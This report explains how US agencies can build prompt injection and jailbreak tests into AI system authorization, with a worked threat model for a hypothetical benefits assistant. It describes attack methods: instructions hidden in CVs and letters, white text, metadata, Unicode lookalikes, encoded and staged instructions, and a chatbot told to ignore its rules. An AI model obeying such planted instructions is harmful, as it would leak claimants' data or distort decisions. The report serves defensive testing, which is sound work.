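# Prompt injection and jailbreak testing before a government AI system is authorized

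## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the decision to authorize a system

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are attacks on software built on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the system's operator or user. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model produce content or take actions that its safety rules forbid. Before a US federal system may run, a senior official must formally accept its risks, a decision called the authorization to operate (ATO). Tests of both attacks are part of the evidence for that decision, and federal policy requires testing before deployment for the AI systems with the highest stakes.

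### How instructions and data end up in one input

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Anything the model needs to take into account must be in that sequence. For an assistant that answers questions about a city's recycling rules, the sequence begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions about the assistant's job, tone and limits. The resident's question follows. The application then searches a document store and adds passages that look relevant, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. If the assistant has tools, which are functions it can call to do things like search records or send an email, the result of each call is also added, and the model reads the whole sequence again before the next step. An agent is a system that carries out a task by repeating this loop.

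Developers label each passage as coming from the operator, the user or a tool, and train the model to give the operator's text more weight. But the labels only influence the model's prediction, and no separate mechanism enforces them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

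Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces prompt injection to a similar flaw, the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists, as he explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Web developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately so that it can never run the text as a command. A language model has no such separation because it only ever predicts the "next token". David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component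 that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its privileges for them.

These two views are compatible, because prompt injection is much the same flaw as SQL injection but the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over. The difference in remedies is what matters to the official who has to accept the risk. A developer can close a SQL injection finding with a code change, whereas most fixes for prompt injection make the attack rarer or less harmful and leave some of the risk in place.

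Researchers are still studying why the role labels fail. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes the attack as low-privilege text gaining the authority of a higher-privilege role. A tester who sees only the outputs cannot tell whether the model misidentified the source of a passage or identified it correctly but did not follow the privilege ranking.

Perfect labelling would not solve everything either. Some instructions inside data are legitimate, as when a user asks an assistant to do what a manager's email requests, so a safeguard has to find the instructions in the data and then decide which ones the model should follow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that hostile data can do damage without containing any instructions. Suppose an invoice contains a false account number. An agent that copies the number into a payment form is following only its user's instructions,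 but the money still goes to the wrong account.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Direct prompt injection comes from the person using the system. For example, a library might instruct its chatbot to discuss only opening hours, and a visitor might tell it to ignore that instruction and write a poem about penguins. If the chatbot writes the poem, the visitor's text has overridden the library's instruction.

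Indirect prompt injection comes from someone who may never use the system. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview, and the model follows the instruction instead of assessing it as part of the CV. NIST calls this kind of attack "agent hijacking" when the target is an agent.

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to break its safety rules. If a developer has trained a model never to swear, and a user gets it to swear by asking it to write lines for a foul-mouthed pirate in a play, the user has jailbroken it.

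| Attack | Who attacks | Who is likely to suffer | Which safeguard fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The operator, or people whose data the system can reach | The priority of the operator's instructions over the user's |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who can write something the system will read | Often the user | The handling of outside material as data only |
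| Jailbreak | Usually the user | People whom the forbidden output could hurt | The restrictions on what the model may produce or do |

Direct and indirect attacks also require different kinds of access. In NIST's taxonomy, a direct attack requires "query access", the ability to send the model messages, while an indirect attack requires "resource control", the ability to alter something the model will read. If an office feeds its incoming post to a language model, anyone who can send the office a letter has resource control.

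A hidden instruction can disable part of the service, for example by telling the model that it has no permission to use its search function. It can also distort an answer the user relies on, or make the model send the user's private information to an outsider. NIST classes these as attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. Jailbreaks mostly serve a fourth goal on NIST's list, misuse, which covers attackers who want to get round the owner's restrictions on what the system will do.

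The terms are less settled than they appear in the table. NIST now treats jailbreaks and direct prompt injection as two kinds of "direct prompting attack". An earlier edition put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison called this a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* counts all agent hijacking as injection but only some jailbreaking of chatbots. One attack can also be both, since an attacker may inject a jailbreak that overrides the system prompt and draws out forbidden content. So an official learns little from being told only that a system passed its prompt injection tests. The testers also have to state who the attacker was, where the text entered the system and what the attacker wanted.

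Testers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. If 3 attempts in 60 succeed, the rate is 5%. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's centre for testing AI security, that shows how much the rate depends on how attacks are counted. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, an open-source framework that gives an agent a legitimate task and plants a malicious one in the data the agent will read. An attack succeeds if the agent completes the planted task.

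CAISI's attacks had an average success rate of 57% across five planted tasks. One task was to send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient, while another was to email out the user's largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a successful attack would do. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%, because a model's output varies from run to run and an attacker who can retry needs only one success. A success rate therefore needs to be reported with the goal of the attack and the number of tries.

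### How an official decides

US agencies follow the procedure in NIST's 2018 *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*. It is meant to ensure accountability by requiring a named senior person to determine that the risk of running the system is acceptable.

The work starts from the *system boundary*, which NIST's glossary defines as every component that the official is to authorize, excluding connected systems with their own authorization. This boundary deserves some suspicion when an application is built on a language model, because a separately authorized records database may sit outside it and still supply text to the model's input and receive the model's tool calls.

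Next the agency categorizes the system by how much harm a failure could do, and selects controls to match. These are safeguards such as access rules, logging and incident procedures, and the agency records them in the security and privacy plans. An assessor then checks whether each control is in place, works as intended and has the desired effect, and writes up any deficiencies. If the agency fixes a deficiency, the assessor retests the control and adds the new finding without changing the original result. If this rule is applied to attack tests, a successful attack stays on the record after the fix.

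The system's owner assembles the authorization package, which contains an executive summary, the plans, the assessment reports, and a "plan of action and milestones" that lists known weaknesses and the planned fixes. If the system handles personal information, the agency's senior privacy official reviews the package before anyone accepts the risk. The package then goes to the authorizing official. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, this is the chief information officer. Only the authorizing official can accept the risk, and NIST does not allow that person to delegate this decision.

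The official can authorize the system, authorize it under restrictions, or refuse. NIST does not list conditional authorization as a separate decision type, because every authorization to operate comes with terms, and normally with an expiry date. The official can tighten those terms by limiting the number of users or the hours of use, requiring heavier logging, or switching off functions. For example, if a benefits assistant reads claimants' letters, looks up their records and drafts emails for staff to approve, an official might allow the drafting but withhold the record lookup until the agency has dealt with a finding. The official can also grant a short authorization when the agency needs to test in the live environment before all the controls are fully in place.

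The official refuses authorization when the risk is unacceptable and no immediate step can reduce it. If the system is already running, all activity stops. The official can also rescind an authorization later, for instance because the agency has broken the terms or let its monitoring lapse.

### FedRAMP certification is not an agency's authorization

Many agencies will use a language model through a commercial cloud service, which brings in a second process, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). FedRAMP certifies cloud services so that each agency does not have to repeat the same assessment of the provider. The certification covers the service, but the agency's authorizing official still accepts the risk of how the agency uses it, including the information it processes, the configuration and the integrations.

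People have confused FedRAMP certification with agency authorization for years. The programme's own term was "FedRAMP authorization" until 2026. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says the term changed to "certification" partly because many people, inside and outside government, took the old one to mean a blanket acceptance of risk across the federal government. Under the rules that took effect in July 2026, an agency must complete the authorization process for any of its systems that uses a certified service, and it should never issue a standalone ATO for the cloud service itself (FedRAMP, 2026). The agency authorizes its own system, with the service as one part.

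In FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization*, the agency first defines the use, users, data flows and prohibited uses. It then compares certified services, checks that it can operate their security features, configures and tests its own implementation, and grants authorization. It may run a short pilot on public or negligible-impact information to reduce uncertainty, but a pilot does not remove the need for authorization.

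The agency must presume that the provider's certification package is adequate. It may ask clarifying questions, but it may not require more material than FedRAMP does unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. An agency that wants a provider's detailed red-team records, which give the results of permitted attacks on the provider's service, may therefore need such a finding. It can plan tests of its own integrations without one.

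### Where the tests sit in the paperwork

The evaluation pack is the set of test plans, results and risk statements that the authorizing official receives before deployment. NIST's framework is older than the term "prompt injection", which dates from 2022, and has no separate document for injection tests, so they have to fit into the existing package. The safeguards against injection belong in the security plan and the test results in the assessment report, with the test plan and logs as supporting evidence. Weaknesses the agency intends to fix later go into the plan of action and milestones. The official can ask for anything else that would help.

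The statement of residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards, is probably the hardest part to write. FedRAMP wants it in terms that the authorizing official and the mission owner can use, and a success rate alone is not enough. The official needs to know what an attacker could get the system to do, to whom, and what would limit the damage. David C says that if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

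### Testing a model and testing a system

The results of model developers' own safety tests can help an agency choose a model that resists known attacks better than other models do. They do not show how well the agency's system resists attacks, because the developers did not test that system.

When an agency builds a system around a model, the data it adds gives hostile text new places to enter and attackers more information to steal. The agency also adds tools, and according to David C the potential impact of an injection then grows to the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. It adds people too. *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo from MITRE, a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, includes an AI system's whole supply chain and the people who work with the system in what an attacker can target. A successful injection in a chatbot that answers questions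 from a public leaflet yields an embarrassing or misleading answer, but with the same model in the benefits assistant, it might put one claimant's details into a draft email to another. Whether that email is sent then depends on how carefully a busy member of staff reads it.

Ordinary code around a model can make the system safer than the model alone. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model reading a stranger's letter would then have no access to tools that the agency would not give the stranger. The developer's tests of the bare model cannot show whether the agency has built such a limit, or whether it works.

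Even good tests of the right system cover only what the testers tried. According to MITRE, red teaming followed by repairs makes a system "safer" in the areas investigated, not safe in general. NIST adds that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment, and that new attacks or changes in the model's capabilities can alter the result. An authorization decision can name the events that trigger a review. For a system built on a rented model, one obvious trigger is the provider replacing that model.

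## What official rules require an agency to test

Before a US agency runs an AI system, White House policy requires testing if the system is "high-impact", and the authorization process separately requires an assessment of the system's security controls. Neither requirement mentions prompt injection or jailbreaks, so an agency that wants attack tests in its evaluation pack has to add them.

### The testing duty in M-25-21

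The first duty comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies carry out policy. In April 2025, its director, Russell Vought, sent agencies memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). In it, he tells them to "develop pre-deployment testing" and prepare plans for reducing risk, both of which should "reflect expected real-world outcomes".

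This applies only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect things like people's rights, safety or access to services. A use can be high-impact even if a person approves every output. Vought lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as deciding who gets a benefit. If an agency thinks a listed use does not meet the definition, it must explain why in writing to its chief AI officer.

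The benefits assistant may or may not count as high-impact, depending on how staff use it. It is high-impact if staff decide claims mainly from its account of a letter and a record. If it only drafts replies about decisions that staff have already made, the agency could argue that it is not. But even then, it can put one claimant's details into an email to another. The category depends mostly on how much weight the system's output carries in a decision, while the damage an injection can do depends on the data and tools the system can reach. The definition also includes effects on privacy, and the more careful reading would count the assistant as high-impact on that ground.

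An agency that rents a model usually cannot inspect its code or training data. Vought lets such an agency test by other means, such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. Querying suits injection tests well, since most attackers have no inside access either. Giving the vendor test data is weaker, because the vendor would probably run it through its own service without the agency's records, tools or staff.

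M-25-21 does not require a red-team exercise or any other adversarial test. It comes closest in a list of sources of risk, where Vought includes "adversarial evasion or manipulation of AI" and gives the example of someone making a system misclassify an input. Agencies must also monitor high-impact systems after deployment for harm to their performance and security. An official could reasonably read the memo's phrase "expected real-world outcomes" to include attacks, since any system that reads letters from the public is likely to receive some hostile ones, but the memo leaves that interpretation to the agency.

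Agencies may have stricter rules of their own. Vought gave them 270 days to revise their cybersecurity policies, including how they authorize AI, and advised them to adopt a generative AI policy with adequate safeguards in the same period. A tester should check the agency's policies before concluding that an injection test isn't required.

The memo also creates a second acceptance of risk. Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency completes an impact assessment, and an internal reviewer who did not help develop the system looks for gaps in the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the person who signs to accept the risk. Vought notes that this process does not replace the authorization to operate, and encourages agencies to assign the risk acceptance to an official accountable for the programme's results. A benefits director might therefore sign for the AI use while the chief information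 officer signs for the system. Unless both receive the attack results, one of them may unknowingly accept a risk.

### Waivers, pilots and the order to stop

A chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices, including testing, for a particular application. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would do more harm than good to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably hold up critical work. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must recertify the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary with the justification.

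M-25-21 exempts pilots from its required practices if they are small and short and the agency's chief AI officer has certified them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, where possible, let people who deal with the system opt in or out. In theory, a pilot system could process real claimants' letters before anyone had done the testing that M-25-21 requires for a full deployment, though it would still need an authorization to operate.

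Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices. If a high-impact use did not comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Transportation, Commerce (which includes NIST), Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither replied nor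 posted an updated inventory.

Some agencies instead reclassified AI uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. FedScoop found very few waivers. In one of them, the Department of Energy's chief AI officer waived the independent review for a document search tool that the department did not class as high-impact.

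These reclassifications may be correct, because an office assistant that drafts documents is often not a principal basis for any decision. But an assistant that reads incoming email and shared files is vulnerable to hidden instructions whatever its category, and M-25-21 no longer requires anyone to test it once an agency removes it from the high-impact group.

FedScoop relied on inventories and agencies' own statements, which are enough to show that compliance was uneven but not what anyone tested. A completed inventory field might mean that an agency spent a week attacking the system or that it checked accuracy on sample documents.

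### Security controls that can carry attack tests

The authorization process applies whether or not a system is high-impact, and it gives an agency a firmer place to put attack tests. Agencies choose their safeguards from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue better known as SP 800-53. Many entries have blanks for the agency to fill in. The penetration testing control, CA-8, is a single sentence that tells the organization to conduct such testing, with one blank for how often and another for which systems or components. (Penetration testing means trying to break into a system, with permission, to find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.)

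The most useful controls here are CA-8, the control assessment in CA-2, and the vulnerability monitoring and scanning in RA-5. CA-2 and CA-8 also have optional extensions, called enhancements, which NIST numbers in brackets. The last column below suggests how an agency might apply each one to the benefits assistant.

| Control | What the agency does | Possible use for the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
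| CA-2, control assessments | Plans, carries out and reports on tests of whether its controls work | Test the limits on record lookup and email drafting with hostile letters |
| CA-2(2), specialized assessments | Adds tests from a list that includes "malicious user testing" and checks for data leakage | Add hidden instructions in letters as a further form of assessment |
| CA-8, penetration testing | Tries to exploit weaknesses in the components it chooses | Attack the whole path from incoming letter to draft email, and repeat when the model changes |
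| CA-8(2), red-team exercises | Simulates an adversary's attempt to compromise its work | Include the staff who approve drafts, to see whether they catch a bad one |
| RA-5, vulnerability monitoring and scanning | Checks regularly for vulnerabilities | Scan the surrounding software and rerun known injections after each change |

The second row needs the extra entry because "malicious user testing" most naturally means testing what a hostile person could type into the assistant, which covers direct injection and jailbreaks. A claimant who hides an instruction in a letter never uses the assistant, so a team that follows the list literally could test every kind of user and still miss indirect injection.

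CA-2 also requires the authorizing official or a designated representative to review and approve the assessment plan before testing starts. The plan must state the scope, the procedures and the test environment, so an official who sees no hostile letters in it can send it back. Fixing the gap then is much easier than discovering it in the finished package, a month before launch.

NIST's guidance on penetration testing applies fairly well to prompt injection and jailbreak testing. It recommends that testers begin with full knowledge of the system, use that to identify likely weaknesses, and then test whether an attacker could exploit them. Everyone agrees on the rules of engagement beforehand, which matters for the benefits assistant because a successful attack may show a tester someone's real records. NIST also treats time, resources and skills as limits on what a test can establish.

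The controls do not mention language models. They do not specify how many times to repeat an attack on a model whose output varies, what counts as success, or whether testers should adapt their attacks to the system or may take them from a fixed list. Repetition alone raised the success rate considerably in CAISI's experiment, so two agencies could both satisfy CA-8 without producing comparable results.

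Assessors may also be unprepared. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) warn in *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework, that assessors whose criteria come from traditional systems may fail to address important AI-specific threats. The framework keeps NIST's procedure but maps each threat to NIST controls for four parts of a system: its operating environment, the software platform, the model and the data. It also includes interview questions for assessors. Agencies can adopt the framework now, but it is advice from a research organization and they don't have to follow it.

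### NIST has not published an overlay for language models

NIST is working on official guidance in the form of overlays, which adapt its control catalogue to a particular technology. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves blank. An overlay for language models could therefore settle many of the questions that CA-8 leaves open.

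NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project's main page, lists five planned use cases: assistants built on generative models, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for developers. The benefits assistant would probably need the overlays for generative assistants and single agents. When NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026, the only overlay text on it was a January outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies. NIST had not posted even a draft overlay for generative AI or agents.

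In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish a draft of the predictive overlay by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June. The generative and agent volumes were to follow during 2026 and 2027, and NIST hoped to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. An agency authorizing a language model in December 2026 cannot wait for the series to be finished.

Parts of the outline would transfer well. NIST suggests running the RA-5 checks at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on the risk. It also lists penetration testing among the other controls it may include.

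In a discussion of unauthorized commands, NIST recommends that systems examine incoming data for system-level commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That may be sensible for a predictive model, but David C calls the comparison dangerous for language models, because a hidden instruction can be an ordinary English sentence that looks nothing like a computer command. If NIST repeats this advice in the generative overlay, agencies could install a filter that satisfies the control but lets most injections through.

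NIST called the project COSAiS, short for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, until October 2026. It renamed the project COSIS after an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". CAISI became CAISSI the same autumn. Documents from before the order keep their wording, so M-25-21 still refers to AI, and anyone looking for the rules has to search for both terms. "SI" covers AI systems of any capability, including a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits.

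### FedRAMP and the USAi agreement

FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules for 2026 cover the cloud services through which agencies rent many of their models. FedScoop reports that early adoption began in July 2026 and that the rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) describes them as the foundation for 20x, a newer certification path where providers show their security with more measurable evidence.

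The way FedRAMP words its rules affects what an agency can infer from a certificate. In a preview, FedRAMP (2026) said it now writes direct commands and leaves anything it does not specify to the provider. In its example, "You MUST paint the exterior of your house", the owner chooses the type and colour of paint. A provider under a general duty to test could therefore choose tests that include no prompt injections. FedRAMP's change log, which runs to 16 November 2026, has no AI-specific entry after September 2025, and so no announcement of an injection test.

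Providers can still use FedRAMP's older path, Rev5, until June 2027. *CA-8(2) Penetration Testing*, from the software vendor Cloudaware, lists red-team exercises among the Rev5 controls for moderate- and high-impact services. It uses NIST's wording, which leaves a blank for the exercises to run.

FedRAMP's AI-specific criteria determine which services it handles first. Since August 2025, it has prioritized conversational AI for everyday use by federal workers (FedRAMP, 2025). To qualify, a provider must offer features such as single sign-on and role-based access control, and guarantee that information from training on a customer's data stays with that customer unless the customer agrees to share it. The provider must also show demand from at least five large agencies or have a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. The first service on the priority list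 was OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise.

None of the criteria concerns prompt injection or jailbreaks. Role-based access can limit what an injected instruction reaches if the agency sets the roles carefully, but the data guarantee addresses a different problem. The criteria are a reasonable way to order a queue, but an official could mistake a service's place at the front for evidence that it resists attacks.

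Guidance written for agencies may come from an agreement that CAISI signed in March 2026 with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of government. GSA runs USAi, a platform where federal staff can try out and adopt AI systems. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop ways to evaluate performance, security and functionality in real work on the platform. The partners also promised guidelines for assessments before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA said other agencies would get evaluation guidelines and checklists for their own use.

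CAISI is a good choice for this because it has already run the kind of experiment agencies need. But neither statement mentions prompt injection or gives a date for the guidelines, and the agreement imposes no requirements on the agencies that use the platform.

### The UK, Australia and Singapore

Australia's rules come closest to explicitly requiring these tests. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28*, part of the government's technical standard for AI, states that agencies "must" test their safety measures, including with incorrect or harmful inputs. It only recommends, with the word "should", that they also carry out adversarial testing, or red-team testing, to try to break security and privacy measures. Jailbreak attempts arguably fall under the requirement, but indirect injection fits better under the recommendation, whose examples include "input attack and evasion", although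 the agency does not use the term "prompt injection".

The UK's guidance is more detailed and less binding. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) sets out a testing framework for public bodies. The framework comes from the Cross-Government Testing Community, which Boban chairs, and testers from several departments reviewed it. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) presents it as a shared baseline that any department can adapt, and Boban describes it as "not a checklist or a rigid standard".

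Boban distinguishes testing the whole system, including its data flows and interfaces, from evaluating the model inside it. One of the framework's nine modules covers behaviour under stress or attack. For generative systems, Boban also recommends including adversarial prompts in ordinary functional testing, and mentions the risk of a chatbot "getting tricked into revealing confidential info". Testing should be more thorough when the possible harm is greater, up to external audits for the riskiest systems.

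The framework also connects test results to the deployment decision more directly than M-25-21. A testing phase normally ends with a formal report that recommends deployment, deployment with conditions, or more work. Ideally, the team has by then fixed every critical issue or found an acceptable workaround. If it cannot fix an ethical or safety problem, the people who govern the project must explicitly accept that problem. A US agency could use this report format in its evaluation pack without changing any federal procedure.

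GovTech Singapore's *Litmus* service tests the safety and security of generative AI applications for the public sector. It can run automatically whenever developers change their code, which makes it much easier to repeat attacks after an update. GovTech still labels it a proof of concept, and its availability does not establish whether agencies have to use it.

### How an agency can comply without testing for injection

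The agency with the benefits assistant could meet M-25-21's requirement for pre-deployment testing and CA-8's requirement for a penetration test without anyone putting a hostile instruction in a letter. Suppose it runs 200 old letters through the assistant, finds nearly all the drafts accurate, and writes a plan for catching the inaccurate ones. It has then tested in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, as M-25-21 asks. If it also hires a company to attack the login page and the network, the assessor can correctly record a penetration test under CA-8.

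Compliance with these rules is evidence that an agency did some testing and that a named person accepted the risk, but whether the tests would have found a weakness depends on which attacks the testers chose and how hard they tried. An agency that has attacked its own system thoroughly but has not finished its appeals process violates M-25-21, even though it knows more about injection than an agency that completed every required field without testing as thoroughly.

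For high-impact systems, the independent reviewer may be the person best placed to notice that nobody tested a hostile letter, because the reviewer had no part in building the assistant and is supposed to look for gaps. The reviewer's comment would go into the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk would have to see it before signing.

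## Working out what the tests must cover

Before anyone attacks the system, a team can draw up its list of tests by working out how outside text gets in and what harm it could do. Security specialists call this threat modelling. It requires the design documents and some time with the people who built the system. The authorizing official can then compare the list with the test plan to see whether the plan leaves anything out, such as letters containing hostile instructions.

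The team lists every channel by which outside text reaches the model, then the data the model can read and the actions it can take. It names the likely attackers and describes each harmful outcome as an event a tester could observe. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, in *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI*, similarly recommends that owners map an agent's workflow to find where an attacker could exploit a weakness. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, in *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*, adds that owners can combine this mapping with "taint tracing", which follows untrusted data through the system.

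### The benefits assistant and its channels

The benefits assistant is invented, but agencies could build something like it today. When a caseworker opens a claim, the assistant reads the claimant's latest letter, looks up the claimant's record and searches the agency's guidance for the relevant rules. It gives the caseworker a summary, with a recommendation on whether the claimant seems eligible, and drafts an email reply. It also saves a note on the case, which it reads the next time the claimant writes.

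Two details of the design affect the tests. The lookup function accepts any claim number because caseworkers often need to check a partner's linked claim. The mail software, not the model, holds each email until a caseworker clicks a button to approve it.

*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a Washington think tank's submission to CAISI, treats every input channel as a possible route for an attack, including databases, documents and other agents. On that basis, an attack could reach the assistant through five channels: letters with their attachments (the most obvious route), claimants' records, the guidance library, caseworkers' requests and the saved notes.

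The records may contain injected instructions even though they sit in the agency's own database, because some fields hold text that claimants typed into an application form. A claimant could have put an instruction in the "other circumstances" box months ago. Taint tracing would reveal this because it follows the text from the form to the database and then to the model. The risk depends on who wrote the text, wherever the agency now keeps it. The guidance library carries the same risk if staff fill part of it by copying pages from other organizations' websites.

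### What the assistant can read and do

The assistant's input always includes the letter, the open record, the notes and its system prompt. It can also fetch any other claimant's record, search the guidance, write a summary, draft an email and save a note. It can't make a payment, so no test needs to check for one.

The same hostile text can cause different problems depending on which tools a system has. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with partner agencies, gives the example of a phishing email that persuades an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The benefits assistant has no download function, so that instruction would fail even if the model tried to follow it. But the assistant can save notes, which lets text from one letter influence how it handles the next. This risk is easier to overlook because saving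 a note seems like harmless record-keeping.

### Who might attack it

A member of the public controls the letters and attachments. They can send as many as they like, and each reply shows them a little more of how the system behaves.

A careless employee can let an attack in without meaning to. Hayum and colleagues mention insiders who paste unvetted content into files that an agent reads. In the benefits office, a caseworker might copy a web page into the guidance library without noticing its hidden text. Testers should therefore plant hidden text in the library, even though only staff can edit it.

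A malicious insider can type requests to the assistant, edit the guidance and find out how the system works. This person can already do much of what they might want without the assistant, so the tests should concentrate on what the assistant adds. For example, a caseworker who looks up an ex-partner's record normally leaves their name in the access log. If the assistant does the lookup, the log may show only the assistant.

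A hostile state might want, for example, the home addresses of exiled dissidents. It has skilled people and plenty of time, and it can practise on models that anyone can download. NIST reports that some attacks developed on such models also work on models that can't be downloaded. But a state would still have to use one of the same five channels, perhaps by posting a letter or recruiting a caseworker. Including a hostile state in the analysis mainly changes how hard the testers should try and how much they should know about the system at the start.

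An assistant that only agency staff use is not necessarily low-risk. Hayum and colleagues accept that a trusted environment lowers the risk, because people with access generally don't attempt injections. But they mean an environment where all the inputs come from trusted people, which excludes an office that opens letters from the public.

### Harmful outcomes as events

"The assistant leaks personal data" is too vague to test, because one tester might count a bare claim number as a leak and another might not. A better version is "a draft to one claimant contains any field from another claimant's record". Testers can fill a test database with invented people who have unusual surnames and payment amounts, then search the drafts for those names and amounts. Researchers similarly study what models memorize by planting easily recognized examples, known as canaries, in the training data.

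The other outcomes need the same treatment:

- **An email goes out without staff approval.** The mail log shows a sent message with no matching click from a caseworker.
- **The eligibility recommendation changes.** The assistant recommends something different when the testers add an attack to an otherwise identical letter. They have to run the clean letter several times first. If it produces "eligible" in seven runs out of ten, one "eligible" after an attack means nothing.
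- **Forbidden content reaches the public.** An email to a claimant contains something on a list that the agency wrote beforehand, such as abuse or advice on forging evidence. Someone usually has to judge this by reading the email.

The results should list near misses separately. If the tool log shows that the assistant looked up a stranger's record but the draft doesn't mention it, the attack partly succeeded, and a different wording might have put the record in the draft. David C recommends logging tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and failed calls can give early warning.

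Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that Singapore's guidance identifies rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data as the two primary risks from agents. An agency that tested only for these could easily miss a changed recommendation, in which the assistant does its normal job and discloses nothing but gives the caseworker the wrong answer.

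### The coverage table

Each row of the table is a channel and each column is a harmful outcome. The entries show roughly how much testing each combination needs.

| Entry channel | Another claimant's record disclosed | Email sent without staff approval | Eligibility recommendation changed | Forbidden content shown to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and attachments | Many tests | Few | Many | Some |
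| Free text in records | Some | Few | Some | Few |
| Guidance library | Few | Few | Some | Few |
| Caseworkers' requests | Some | Few | None | None |
| Saved notes | Some | Few | Many | Few |

The first row needs the most work because anyone can send a letter. Disclosure and changed recommendations also depend on what the model does with the text, which varies from run to run, so a few attempts would prove little.

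The approval column needs only a few tests because ordinary software holds the emails until a person approves them. The testers have to check that nothing bypasses the approval button, and once they have, it matters little which channel the hostile text came from. If the model decided when to ask for approval, the whole column would need many tests. The approval must also cover the actions that matter. Hayum and colleagues write that an agent creates only an "illusion of oversight" if it takes 50 actions and presents 3 of them to a person.

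Two cells need no tests because the attacker would gain nothing. A caseworker can already write whatever recommendation they like and type abuse into an email, so they don't need to trick the assistant into writing either. The team should write down the reason for each "none", since a design change can make that reason wrong. If the agency later opened the assistant to claimants through a chat window, the row for typed requests would need many jailbreak tests.

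The guidance library has "some" in the recommendation column, although few people can edit it, because one altered page could affect every claim decided under the rule on that page.

The team has to choose what to test because the number of runs grows quickly. Suppose the testers try one attack idea in four forms and three languages, and run each version five times. That makes 60 runs for a single cell and 1,200 for all 20. Most of those runs would go to cells where an attack is unlikely or would do little damage.

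### Hidden text, scans and other languages

A test plan that includes hostile letters is still too narrow if every hidden instruction is a plain English sentence in a typed document. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists other ways to hide an instruction in a submitted file: white text on a white page, metadata, hidden comments, and Unicode characters that look like ordinary letters. NIST adds encoded instructions that the model can decode, and staged attacks, in which the first instruction sends the model to another document for the rest.

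Many benefits letters arrive on paper, and the agency scans them. The testers need to know whether separate software turns the scan into text or the model reads the image itself, because an attack might work on one and not the other. White text disappears when someone prints a letter, but the scanner may pick up very faint text that the caseworker doesn't notice.

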